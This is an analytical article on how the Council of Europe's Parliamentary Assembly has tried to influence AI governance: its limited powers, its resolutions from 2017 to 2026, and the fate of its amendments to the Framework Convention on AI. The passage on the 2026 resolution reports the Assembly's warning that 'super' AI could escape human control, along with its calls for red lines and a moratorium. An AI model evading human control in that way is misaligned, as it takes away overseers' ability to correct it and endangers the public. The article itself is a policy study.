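# The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and its influence on AI governance

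## What the Assembly can and cannot do

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, or the Assembly) consists of 306 members of national parliaments. They meet in Strasbourg to debate human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to advise the governments of 46 European states. The Assembly cannot pass laws, but it has pressed those governments for binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). How much it can influence them depends first on which powers its founders gave it.

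Ten governments founded the Council of Europe in May 1949 by signing a treaty, its Statute, in London. The organisation aims for greater unity among its members in defence of common ideals, above all human rights. Article 1 of the Statute excludes national defence from its work. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are members. Other members include the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Switzerland. Russia ceased to be a member in March 2022.

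The Council of Europe works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first international treaty on AI and is open to states outside Europe. EU institutions, by contrast, can adopt laws that apply directly in every member state, such as the AI Act.

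The Council of Europe has two organs under Article 10 of its Statute. The Committee of Ministers consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, with one vote per state, and under Article 13 it alone acts on the organisation's behalf. The Assembly, the "deliberative organ" (Article 22), debates and presents its conclusions to the Committee. *The institutional balance at the Council of Europe* (2006), written for the Assembly by Peter Schieder, an Austrian member, concluded that the Assembly was conceived in the Statute "mainly as a consultative organ" and that the Committee of Ministers held most decision-making power.

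Under Article 25, each national parliament elects or appoints representatives to the Assembly from among its own members, so voters do not elect the Assembly directly. Each representative may have a substitute. Seats range from two for the smallest states, such as Monaco, to 18 for France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Delegations should reflect the balance of parties in their national parliaments as far as their size allows, so they include both governing and opposition members. The work is part-time, since the Assembly's ordinary session may not exceed 31 days a year.

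The Assembly elects the Council of Europe's Secretary General, its Commissioner for Human Rights and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. It can also refuse to ratify the credentials of a national delegation. None of these powers gives the Assembly a vote on the content of a rule about AI.

### Three kinds of text

The Assembly has the right to adopt three kinds of text. The definitions and majorities below come from the rulebook adopted through PACE's *Restructuring and streamlining of the Assembly’s Rules of Procedure* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027. Efstathiou, the member in charge of the revision, presented it in *Restructuring and streamlining of the Rules of Procedure* (2026) as a tidying exercise without significant "material" changes, so these definitions and majorities also describe the earlier practice.

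A text usually begins as a motion of at most 300 words, signed by at least 20 members from five or more national delegations. The Bureau, the Assembly's steering group, decides whether to send it to a committee. A rapporteur, the committee member responsible for the subject, then drafts a report containing one or more draft texts. The full Assembly debates the report, votes on amendments and then votes on each text as a whole. Opinions instead begin with a request from the Committee of Ministers.

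| | Resolution | Recommendation | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The Assembly's own decision or view | A proposal that only governments can carry out | A view on a matter the Committee of Ministers has referred, such as a draft treaty |
| Majority of votes cast | More than half | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| Recipient | Usually states, national parliaments or international bodies | Committee of Ministers | Committee of Ministers |
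| What the recipient must do | Nothing | Consider it and, by established practice, reply | Consider it; accepting amendments is optional |
| Articles of the Statute | 23 and 29 | 15, 22, 23 and 29 | 23 |

A narrow majority can put a position on record in a resolution, but Article 29 requires a two-thirds majority to send the governments a request.

PACE's web page *The powers of the Assembly* describes the 46 governments as "obliged to respond" to a recommendation, but no article of the Statute spells out such a duty. Under Article 15, the Committee of Ministers considers what action to take, either "on the recommendation of" the Assembly or on its own initiative, and a practice of written replies has developed from this. In 1994 the Committee agreed to adopt its replies by a two-thirds majority, so one government cannot hold up a reply alone. Delay evidently remained a problem in 2006, when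 Schieder wanted the Committee to tell the Assembly which states were blocking replies more than six months after a recommendation.

Even if the Committee agrees with the Assembly, it cannot legislate. Under Article 15 it can issue its own recommendation, which is guidance to governments, and later ask them what they have done about it. An Assembly recommendation, by contrast, is a request to the Committee. The Committee can also conclude a treaty, which each state is free not to ratify. An idea from the Assembly therefore needs governments' agreement twice before it becomes law anywhere, first collectively in Strasbourg and then individually at home.

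Article 23 of the Statute provides for Assembly opinions only on matters that the Committee of Ministers chooses to refer. In April 1999, however, the Committee promised to consult the Assembly on all draft treaties, with a possible exception for a few purely technical ones. The Assembly now describes its opinion as a required step before adoption. This guarantees it a chance to comment, as it did on the Framework Convention in Opinion 303 (2024). It cannot veto a treaty, and the Committee may adopt one without any of the Assembly's amendments.

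### The second mandate

Members of the Assembly also sit in their national parliaments, where they do make law. A member who votes for a text in Strasbourg can table or amend a bill at home, or question a minister. National parliaments also usually have to approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. Schieder saw this dual mandate as the reason the Assembly was a "natural partner" for following up the Council of Europe's decisions in the member states.

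The channel matters more because the formal route to ratification has no effective deadline. In 1951 the Committee of Ministers resolved that each government should submit a new convention to its competent national authorities within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. According to a note the Council of Europe added to the Statute, governments have not applied this rule in practice. Someone therefore has to ask the minister when the ratification bill is coming, and an Assembly member is well placed to do so.

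But members are not obliged to ask about the Assembly's work in their national parliaments. Many are in opposition, where they can raise a subject more easily than they can win a vote. If a parliament acts, the Assembly's influence may be very hard to separate from that of party leaders, civil servants or the EU. The dual mandate is a plausible source of influence, but evidence for it has to come from national parliaments, because a vote in Strasbourg shows only that the Assembly adopted a text its members could promote at home.

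### AI and migration: a request and its answer

In a recent example of the formal procedure, the Assembly adopted a resolution and a recommendation on the use of AI in migration on 3 October 2025, both based on a single committee report. Agence Europe's *Use of AI in migration management must respect human rights* identifies the rapporteur as Petri Honkonen, a Finnish member of the liberal group ALDE.

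The longer text was Resolution 2628, PACE's *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025). In it the Assembly welcomed some uses of AI, among them search and rescue at sea and information for migrants in their own languages. It wanted others banned. The list included automated assessments of whether an asylum seeker is credible, emotion recognition, and risk profiling by nationality or ethnicity. The Assembly gave two grounds: these tools lack scientific validity, and they are incompatible with Articles 3 and 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibit inhuman treatment and discrimination. It also called for:

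- a ban on AI-driven mass surveillance of people in transit, for example with drones and facial recognition;
- human rights impact assessments before authorities deploy a system;
- human caseworkers who keep the decision in asylum procedures;
- a ban on sharing biometric data with a country of origin where there is any risk of persecution.

No state has to act on any of this. The Assembly put its requests to the Committee of Ministers in Recommendation 2300 (2025), a much shorter companion text with the same title. It asked the Committee to encourage ratification of the Framework Convention, plan training and awareness-raising, and strengthen co-operation with the EU, the United Nations and civil society. Its more demanding requests were for new standards. It urged the Committee to prepare a recommendation guiding member states on AI in migration management, and called for strong, enforceable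 safeguards and a code of good practice, which could form part of that recommendation.

The Committee adopted its reply on 29 April 2026, almost seven months later, after sending the request to its expert bodies for information and possible comments. The Committee of Ministers' *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2026) agreed with the Assembly about ratification, training and co-operation, but promised little that was new even on these points. Migration staff had already begun to familiarise people with the issues, and future updates of the organisation's online courses might cover AI and migration "as resources allow".

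The Committee neither accepted nor rejected the new recommendation. It pointed to a Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence, which the Steering Committee for Human Rights, a body of government experts, had adopted in November 2025. The Handbook explains to officials how existing human rights standards may apply to AI in public administration, including in immigration and border control. The Committee also cited the Handbook in response to the call for safeguards and a code.

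A handbook is weaker than the Committee recommendation the Assembly had requested. A recommendation would not have been binding either, but governments would have adopted it jointly, and the Committee could have asked them to report on how they had acted on it. It is also difficult to credit the Assembly with the Handbook, which was adopted only about a month after the Assembly's vote, so drafting was very probably well advanced by the time of the vote. The Committee did not individually discuss the tools that the Assembly wanted banned.

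The Committee of Ministers objected to some of the resolution's wording about the scope and content of the Framework Convention, which it called "not fully congruent" with the treaty's text. It did not say which passages it meant, but two are likely candidates. One states that the Convention limits biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily data) to strictly necessary and proportionate cases. The other urges states to ratify the Convention and can be read as saying that the treaty explicitly prohibits AI applications that violate the right to seek asylum. The Convention sets out general principles and has no article on biometric categorisation or asylum.

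The Committee then recalled that, under Article 23 of the Framework Convention, specific recommendations on interpreting and applying the treaty fall to the Conference of the Parties, the body of states that have joined it. In April 2026 the Committee was still calling this a "future" body. The Assembly had therefore learned that its reading of the treaty carried no authority before the body responsible for interpreting it had started work. The objection is legally fair, but it closes off one of the few ways an assembly without legislative power might have stretched a treaty, which is to describe its general principles as if they already contained specific limits.

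### Decoration or engine?

*The rise of international Parliaments* (Schimmelfennig, Winzen and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for exchanges like this one. It examines why governments keep attaching parliamentary bodies to international organisations but give them at best a consultative role. It finds two familiar answers unconvincing, that governments delegate because it is useful and that they have absorbed democratic norms, and proposes "strategic legitimation" instead. A body that resembles a national parliament helps an organisation look democratic to audiences at home and abroad, while its lack of power ensures that it does not effectively constrain the governments. On this view, governments wanted the Assembly to be weak, so its weakness is not an oversight that a later reform might correct.

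The argument rests on a statistical analysis of the world's most relevant international organisations and on case studies from several regions. The Council of Europe is not among the case studies, so the book offers only a general expectation about the Assembly. It also mainly explains why such bodies exist, but a government may set up an assembly for appearances and later find that its members have their own ideas, publicity and allies.

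AIV's *The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe* (2005), a report by the Dutch government's advisory council on international affairs, called the Assembly the "engine" of the Council of Europe's work on setting standards and supervising compliance. It stressed the Assembly's authority to speak and make recommendations on every part of the Council's mandate. This authority means the Assembly can put a subject on the agenda before governments are ready for it. Its committees can also build up expertise, and its members, unlike diplomats, can claim to speak for voters. Habegger's *Democratic accountability of international organizations* (2010) drew lessons for the United Nations from the Assembly and its counterpart at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

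The Assembly says that it inspired around 40 per cent of the Council of Europe's more than 200 conventions, including the European Convention on Human Rights. If that is even roughly right, its role is more than ceremonial. But "inspired" could mean that the Assembly proposed a treaty nobody else had considered, or that it called for one governments were already contemplating, and the Assembly gives no criterion for distinguishing the two.

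The migration exchange fits the sceptical reading better, though not perfectly. The Committee agreed most readily where agreeing committed it to little, and it answered the request for a new standard by pointing to a document it already had. But it had to answer in public, and ministers who thought the resolution was merely symbolic would probably not have corrected its account of a treaty.

None of these works assesses what the Assembly has done on AI, and their general conclusions may not apply to it. If the Assembly is an engine, its ideas on AI should appear in its own texts before governments take them up, and there should be some evidence that governments took them from those texts. If the sceptics are right, governments will mostly have accepted proposals that matched what they already planned to do.

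## The Assembly's calls for binding rules, 2017 to 2026

The dated documents show a different order of events from the one in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025), which credits the Assembly with starting the process that led to the treaty. Rotenberg, who runs an AI policy organisation and took part in the drafting, writes that the Assembly "took the lead" in 2019 by calling for a legally binding instrument, and that the governments then set up an expert committee.

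### 2017: guidelines, and one binding request

On 28 April 2017 the Assembly adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. The rapporteur was Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member. As well as AI, the recommendation covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, brain science and the prospect of human beings "augmented" by machines.

The Assembly proposed guidelines for AI. One would make clear that responsibility for an act always lies with a human being, even if nobody directly ordered the act that caused the damage. Another would keep every robot or AI system under human control, so that people could withdraw any power they had given it. The Assembly also wanted common standards for courts that use AI, and new rights, such as a right to refuse profiling and a right for people in care to choose human contact over a robot.

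The Assembly's only request for binding rules in its 2017 recommendation concerned Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. It urged the Committee of Ministers to finish modernising the convention "without further delay". It did not ask for an AI treaty, but it called for co-operation with the EU and UNESCO towards a consistent international legal framework, without saying what form this should take. The European Parliament had asked for EU civil-law rules on robotics two months earlier.

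The Committee of Ministers replied on 17 October in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). It agreed with the "general thrust" and answered most of the requests by pointing to work already under way. It had sent the Assembly a draft protocol to Convention 108 in July. A bioethics conference was due in October, and the data protection committee planned to look at AI in 2018 and 2019. The Committee of Ministers "noted" the proposed guidelines and expected existing activities to cover some of them.

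The bureau of the data protection committee responded more warmly in comments appended to the reply, commending the Assembly's call for speed and regretting that the modernisation was still unfinished after six years. The draft protocol included a right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means without having one's views considered. The Council of Europe adopted the protocol in 2018. The Assembly had therefore supported a binding rule that matters for AI, but it did so by urging faster completion of a reform that others had begun.

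One of the proposed guidelines, which called for common standards for courts, may have influenced a later charter. In December 2018, 20 months after the Assembly made the proposal, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. However, the Committee of Ministers had not mentioned such a charter in its reply, and the timing is weak evidence of influence because many bodies were discussing the same subject.

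### 2019: the governments order a study

In February 2019 the Council of Europe and Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, held a conference on AI in Helsinki. The conclusions, published as the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), were cautious. They envisaged more guidelines for particular sectors, a search for gaps in existing rules and, on that basis, an assessment of whether further measures were needed.

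Thorbjørn Jagland, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, went further in *Ready for Future Challenges*, a report to the foreign ministers for their meeting in May. He called for "clear, binding and enforceable rules" and proposed that the Committee of Ministers explore whether a new legal instrument on AI was feasible. The report's section on AI cites the Committee of Ministers, the Commissioner for Human Rights and several expert bodies, but no Assembly text.

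The ministers acted on the proposal on 17 May 2019. In the Committee of Ministers' *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), they instructed their deputies to examine the feasibility and possible elements of a legal framework for the "development, design and application" of AI. Jagland had used the same phrase, and the ministers took the decision under an agenda item devoted to his report. They softened his legal "instrument" to a "framework", which can include non-binding texts. They mentioned the Assembly only in a general expression of support for the organisation's human rights work.

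On 11 September 2019 the deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study by the end of 2021. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), gave each member government one vote. The Assembly, like the European Court of Human Rights and the congress of local authorities, could send representatives at its own expense but without a vote. The terms do not credit the Assembly with the idea.

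Other accounts from inside the organisation don't trace CAHAI to the Assembly either. An information note by the Council of Europe (2019), written in October for its human rights steering committee, traces CAHAI directly to the ministers' decision in May and places the Assembly's activity in a "snapshot of other" work. Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, linked the governments' decision to the Helsinki conference, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*.

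The Assembly's activity at that point consisted of a motion of 9 April 2019, in which its Committee on Political Affairs and Democracy called for national and international regulatory frameworks to ensure democratic governance of AI. The motion is the best evidence for Rotenberg's version because it came more than five weeks before the ministers' decision. But Jagland's report was already circulating. IRPCoalition's *Report by the Secretary General for the Ministerial Session in Helsinki* (2019), a message forwarded to an internet-rights mailing list on the night of 9 April, had the report attached and pointed readers to the page on AI.

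A motion is only the first step towards an Assembly text, and the Assembly as a whole had not yet voted on anything or asked the governments for anything. The committee appointed the Italian member Deborah Bergamini as rapporteur on 25 June, after the ministers had ordered their study. In *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence*, Bergamini (2020) acknowledged Jagland's call for a strategic approach and wrote that the Committee of Ministers had repeatedly stressed the potential need for a regulatory framework.

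### The package of October 2020

Bergamini's report was the most general part of a package that the Assembly's Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, adopted by videoconference in October 2020. The package covered seven subjects:

- democratic governance of AI;
- policing and criminal justice;
- discrimination;
- health care;
- labour markets;
- "autonomous" vehicles;
- brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine.

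To give the reports a common basis, Bergamini described five principles in an appendix that applied to all of them.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand how a system works and how it produces its results |
| Justice and fairness | The system does not discriminate, and people can challenge its results and obtain redress |
| Human responsibility | A human being is accountable and legally liable for decisions that affect individual rights |
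| Safety and security | The system is robust, resists outside interference and does not perform unintended actions |
| Privacy | The system respects binding data protection rules wherever it processes personal data |

Bergamini took the Assembly's principles from research that had found broad agreement among existing AI ethics guidelines, but conceded that those guidelines differed sharply on what to do in practice. The treaty later included similar principles. This overlap alone does not prove that its drafters took them from the Assembly, because they could have found most of them in the same guidelines.

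The package's case against self-regulation was more distinctive. Bergamini accepted that companies' ethics statements can educate staff and give critics a standard for judging conduct. But the statements do not make anyone accountable, because a company writes its own principles and can drop whatever it set up to apply them. Google, for example, closed an ethics board in 2019 less than two weeks after launching it, following a controversy over its membership.

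Bergamini then argued that penalties after the event would not be enough either. Large companies can usually afford the fines, and it is often impossible to undo the harm once a technology is in use. The law should therefore provide for an independent body with enough technical, legal and ethical expertise to act beforehand. Without one, Bergamini expected most states to tolerate violations by powerful transnational companies in order to pursue a vital interest. This is a good reason for international oversight, but a treaty would depend on the same states for enforcement, a difficulty the report leaves open.

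The Assembly adopted the main points in Resolution 2341, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020). It called voluntary principles "inadequate and insufficient" because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight, and it asked for an independent and proactive oversight mechanism. The vote was unanimous, according to the Assembly's *Establishing a ‘legally binding instrument’ for democratic governance of AI*.

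The Assembly made its request to the governments in a companion text of the same title, Recommendation 2181 (2020), which asked the Committee of Ministers to support a legally binding instrument on AI, possibly a convention. The Assembly wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address all stakeholders and include mechanisms to ensure its implementation. The phrase "all stakeholders" was significant because it would bring in companies that develop or use AI on their own account, as well as public authorities. CAHAI's terms of reference had not specified whether the rules should be binding or to whom they should apply.

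By then CAHAI was well into its work. The Assembly welcomed the new committee in both texts, and in the resolution it called on the participating states to work towards a binding instrument. In July, Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020) had reported that CAHAI would decide by the end of the year whether such a treaty should go ahead. Aravot's *PACE committee urges ‘democratic governance’ of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported that the Assembly's political affairs committee had backed a binding treaty in early September. A CAHAI working group had a draft of the study, the Council of Europe's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020), on 13 October, nine days before the Assembly adopted its recommendation.

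### The ministers answer with their own decision

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in mid-December 2020, at a meeting that the Assembly's President, Rik Daems, helped to open. The study invited the Committee of Ministers to have CAHAI work out the elements of a legal framework, which could include a binding instrument alongside non-binding ones, according to MediaLaws' *Council of Europe’s artificial intelligence expert committee CAHAI adopts feasibility study*.

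On 21 May 2021, in Hamburg, the ministers gave this work priority. They asked their deputies to focus particularly on a framework that could include a binding "transversal" instrument, meaning one that applies across sectors. They wanted negotiations to start by May 2022.

The Committee of Ministers answered the Assembly only after that, on 7 July 2021. Its reply, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), consists largely of a quotation from the Hamburg decision, in which the ministers had taken note of CAHAI's work. The Committee did not say that the Assembly's recommendation had played any part. It also gave no separate answer on the life cycle, the inclusion of all stakeholders or mechanisms for carrying out the treaty, the points on which the Assembly had been more specific than CAHAI's mandate.

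The Committee of Ministers relied on the same decision, and made no new commitments, when it replied to two of the more specialised recommendations that autumn. In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), it said that in future work it would "bear in mind" the Assembly's concern about equality. In *Justice by algorithm* (2021), it agreed with the Assembly that AI in policing may bring significant benefits if properly regulated and serious risks to human rights if not.

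### Who first pushed for a treaty?

| Date | The Assembly | Other Council of Europe bodies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Recommendation 2102: guidelines on AI and faster data protection reform | |
| April 2019 | Committee motion for national and international regulatory frameworks | Secretary General's proposal to explore a new legal instrument, in circulation by 9 April |
| May 2019 | | Ministers' order for a feasibility study |
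| September 2019 | | Creation of CAHAI |
| October 2020 | Recommendation 2181: a binding instrument | Draft feasibility study |
| December 2020 | | CAHAI's adoption of the study, with a binding instrument as an option |
| May 2021 | | Ministers' decision to focus on a framework that can include a binding instrument |

The dates do not support the claim that the Assembly started the process. Rotenberg seems to have dated the Assembly's 2020 texts to 2019. The phrases he uses for its demands in 2019, a "cross-cutting regulatory framework" and a "legally binding instrument governing" AI, appear in Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181, both from 2020. The Assembly did raise human control and responsibility in 2017, two years before the ministers ordered their study, which makes it an early advocate of rules on AI, though not of a treaty.

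Jagland proposed examining a legal framework, the ministers adopted the proposal in very similar words, and the Assembly welcomed their decision afterwards.

The Assembly asked for a binding instrument seven months before the ministers decided to focus on one, and before CAHAI had adopted its study. It is fair to say that the Assembly reinforced the process, in the limited sense that it publicly supported the more demanding option while that option was still open. It is much less certain that its support changed any government's mind. CAHAI was already due to settle whether the framework should be binding, Jagland had called for binding rules in 2019, and the ministers cited CAHAI in their decision.

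The one official credit concerns a later stage. The Explanatory Report to the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Assembly's texts on all seven subjects, along with texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU, among the documents "taken into account" during the negotiation and adoption of the treaty. This confirms that the negotiators had the Assembly's work before them, but the list does not identify any provision that came from it. The report's account of the negotiating mandate begins with CAHAI's final paper and the ministers' instruction.

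### 2026: red lines and "super AI"

Bergamini was also the rapporteur for Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 24 June 2026. By then the treaty existed, and the Assembly urged states to ratify it so that it could enter into force. It also said that efforts to make AI safe and put it under democratic control were not keeping pace with the technology.

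The Assembly's boldest proposals concern "super" AI. It warned that new developments could lead to AI that surpasses human abilities and escapes human control, "with disastrous consequences". It asked member and observer states to consider drawing "clear red lines" that developers of certain technologies may not cross, and declaring a moratorium on developing super AI. It did not specify which technologies the red lines should cover, how to recognise a super AI before someone builds one, or what would end the moratorium.

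These proposals go beyond the treaty the Assembly was asking states to ratify. As Rotenberg explains, the Framework Convention requires its parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban where an AI system's risks may be incompatible with human rights. But it generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which a moratorium on development would have to cover. The Assembly also asked states to reflect on regulating AI for national security and defence, but the treaty excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

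The Assembly also proposed that all states worldwide consider creating a multilateral body dedicated exclusively to overseeing AI. The body could develop common standards and a regulatory framework, and co-ordinate the initiatives of existing organisations. In 2020 the Assembly had wanted an independent oversight mechanism within a Council of Europe instrument. The new proposal applies a similar idea on a much larger scale.

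However, the wording is weaker than in 2020, when the Assembly recommended that governments support a binding instrument. This time it asked states to "consider" a moratorium and a world body. It also called for measures to make Europe more competitive, including fewer barriers to innovation, more investment in computing infrastructure and greater tolerance of "controlled risk-taking", so a government could quote the resolution in support of either caution or faster development.

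The procedure also requires less of governments. Resolution 2662 does not refer to a companion recommendation, which would call for a reply from the Committee of Ministers. Any response would have to come from individual states or national parliaments. The Assembly encouraged those parliaments to set up their own committees on AI.

The Assembly's committees have continued to press for tighter rules in particular fields. PACE reports in a news item that its Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination wants stronger regulation of AI to protect women and girls from gender bias and from violence committed using technology. The committee warned that AI can make discrimination faster, less visible and harder to challenge.

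## The Assembly's opinion on the AI treaty and what became of it

In April 2024 the Assembly used its one formal chance to change the Framework Convention and proposed eleven amendments. None of them appears in the treaty that the governments adopted a month later. The Assembly had also taken part in the two years of negotiations before its opinion, but its representative was not present when the governments settled the most disputed question, how far the treaty would apply to private companies.

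### In the plenary, outside the drafting group

In 2021 the Committee of Ministers decided to create the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which succeeded CAHAI and negotiated the treaty. The CAI held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The Council of Europe's member states negotiated alongside the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

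Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the socialist group, attended several of the plenary meetings on behalf of the Assembly. She had chaired its Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in 2022 and 2023. She could submit comments and proposed wording, and present them orally where necessary. But the CAI negotiated much of the treaty in a drafting group that met before the plenaries and admitted only potential parties. In her report to the Assembly, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) objected that this group had decided some of the final compromises at the very last stage, leaving the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

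Ævarsdóttir complained that the CAI had departed from the Council of Europe's usual practice by closing the drafting. Jan Kleijssen, by then a former Council of Europe director, also criticised the negotiations for moving away from the open model originally planned. Governments can argue that closed drafting is justified because only they will be bound by the result.

The Assembly had little time to prepare its opinion. The CAI submitted its draft on 15 March 2024 to the Committee of Ministers, which passed it to the Assembly on 20 March and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. The Assembly had committed to answering in April so that the ministers could adopt the treaty on schedule. Its legal affairs committee had appointed Ævarsdóttir rapporteur on 4 March, before the draft was finished. The Assembly debated her report under urgent procedure and adopted Opinion 303 on 18 April. The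 ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

### The fate of the eleven amendments

In Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (PACE, 2024), the Assembly "warmly" welcomed the draft and then listed its proposed amendments. The table compares these amendments with the final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) and with the explanatory report, an official commentary that helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

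| | The Assembly's proposal | Final treaty | Explanatory report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow restrictions only where necessary for national security or defence (Article 3.2) | Parties need not apply the treaty to activities protecting national security | Interference with human rights must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate under other treaties |
| 2 | Delete the exclusion of national defence (Article 3.4) | Defence still excluded | Wording comes from the Council of Europe's Statute |
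| 3 | Name free and fair elections among the processes to protect (Article 5.1) | No mention | Gives elections as an example |
| 4 | Add an article on preserving health and the environment (Chapter III) | No article; a mention in the preamble | No such duty |
| 5 | Refer to judicial authorities or judicial review for complaints (Article 14.2.c) | "Competent authorities" only | Suggests oversight bodies, not courts |
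| 6 | Refer to human review (Article 15.1) | No mention | Gives human review as an example |
| 7 | Add the environment to risk management (Article 16) | No mention | Assessments can consider it "where appropriate" |
| 8 | Require mechanisms for bans, moratoria or limits on incompatible uses (Article 16.4) | Parties must assess the need for such measures | Each party decides which uses are incompatible |
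| 9 | Add an article protecting whistleblowers (Chapter VI) | No article | Describes protection as "one option, in some cases" |
| 10 | List the powers of national oversight bodies, such as investigation (Article 26.2) | "Necessary powers", without a list | No list |
| 11 | Give national parliaments and the Assembly a role in follow-up (Chapter VII) | No article | No mention |

The Assembly did not cause most of the partial matches in the last column. By Ævarsdóttir's own account, the draft commentary already mentioned elections, human review, whistleblowers and the environment. Her amendments would have moved these points from the non-binding commentary into the treaty.

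On judicial review, the Assembly would have accepted a change to the commentary alone, but it did not get one. The final commentary still refers complainants to the oversight bodies in "Article 25", although these bodies are in Article 26. Ævarsdóttir had cited the same wrong number from the draft, which suggests that nobody revised the sentence after the Assembly's opinion.

The Assembly seems more likely to have influenced the commentary on national security. Ævarsdóttir suggested that it could clarify the usual human rights test for security measures, which requires them to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. The final commentary includes this test. The drafters may have added it at her suggestion, or she may have been asking them to expand on something already there. Its inclusion does not narrow the national security exemption.

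Several of the amendments would have restored text that the CAI had taken out. Drafts from December 2023 and January 2024 had contained a provision on health and the environment and a reference to human review. Earlier versions had also protected whistleblowers and included stronger wording on bans. The new Article 3.2 drew partly on an option from December 2023. The negotiators had already seen these ideas and dropped them, so a non-binding opinion delivered a month before adoption was unlikely to change their minds.

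Even if the governments had accepted the amendments, the Assembly could not have claimed sole credit for all of them, because CAHAI had already recommended human review and whistleblower protection in 2021. The proposal for parliamentary involvement was more the Assembly's own, though Ævarsdóttir modelled it on a clause governments had accepted before, Article 70 of the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women. Without such a clause, the Assembly can still debate the AI treaty, but it has no treaty right to take stock of how states apply it.

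### National security: exemption or restriction?

Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on private companies but not to accept a full exemption for national security. Under the Assembly's version of Article 3.2, the treaty would have applied to security activities. A government could have restricted its application only where necessary, and would have had to justify doing so.

The drafters answered that security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Ævarsdóttir replied that those duties exist outside the treaty anyway, and that referring to them does not change the nature of the exemption. States also do not have to report on their use of the exemption. She pointed out that other human rights treaties and the modernised data protection convention cover national security while allowing limited restrictions.

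The Council of Europe's Statute provides a firmer basis for excluding defence, but Ævarsdóttir argued that human rights treaties still apply when military activities interfere with people's rights. She feared that a treaty aimed mainly at public authorities would cover much less if it left out both security and defence.

### Why the Assembly saw a loophole for companies

Article 3.1 divides AI activities according to who carries them out. Suppose a city hires a company to screen benefit claims with AI. The company is acting on behalf of a public authority, so Article 3.1(a) applies the whole treaty to its work. If a bank uses the same software to screen its own loan applicants, Article 3.1(b) applies instead. The state must then "address" the risks in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and has to declare how it will do so. It can choose between two methods:

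- applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors;
- taking "other appropriate measures".

Under the second option, the state still has a binding duty to act and must still meet its existing human rights obligations. But according to the explanatory report, it does not necessarily have to pass a law, and administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough. It can also amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that choose this option to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but the treaty sets no deadline.

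The negotiators had considered stricter versions. One option in the December 2023 draft, which Ævarsdóttir supported, covered private actors without a separate regime. Later proposals would have let states opt out. She could have accepted a conditional opt-out, under which the whole treaty would apply to companies unless a state declared otherwise. The final text, which she called a system "à la carte", has no such default.

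In Opinion 303 the Assembly called the different treatment of the private sector a "significant loophole", since private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It also objected that states' obligations would be hard to predict, and pointed out that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights already requires governments to protect people from abuses by private actors. The treaty also fell short of the Assembly's 2020 request for an instrument addressed to all stakeholders.

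Yet none of the eleven amendments would have closed this loophole. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to expect all the parties to reopen a compromise that had been so hard to reach. The Assembly instead called on Council of Europe member states to choose full application when they ratify, and on the future Conference of the Parties to review how all parties deal with companies. Ævarsdóttir saw the duty to report to the Conference, also part of the compromise, as some compensation.

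This was a sensible use of limited power, because each government can act on the appeal independently, without renegotiating the treaty. But it meant that the Assembly's formal amendments left out the provision it had criticised most strongly.

### Do the five principles show influence?

The best evidence of influence on the treaty's content comes from the principles the Assembly had endorsed in 2020. Ævarsdóttir matched them to articles of the draft:

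| Principle of 2020 | Articles of the treaty |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 10, 14, 15 and 17 |
| Human responsibility | 9 |
| Safety and security | 12, on reliability |
| Privacy | 11 |

The Assembly said it was "satisfied" that the draft reflected most of its principles, though it would have preferred the draft to make some of them, such as privacy and equality, individual rights. The treaty also covers the whole life cycle of AI systems and provides for follow-up, both of which the Assembly had requested in 2020.

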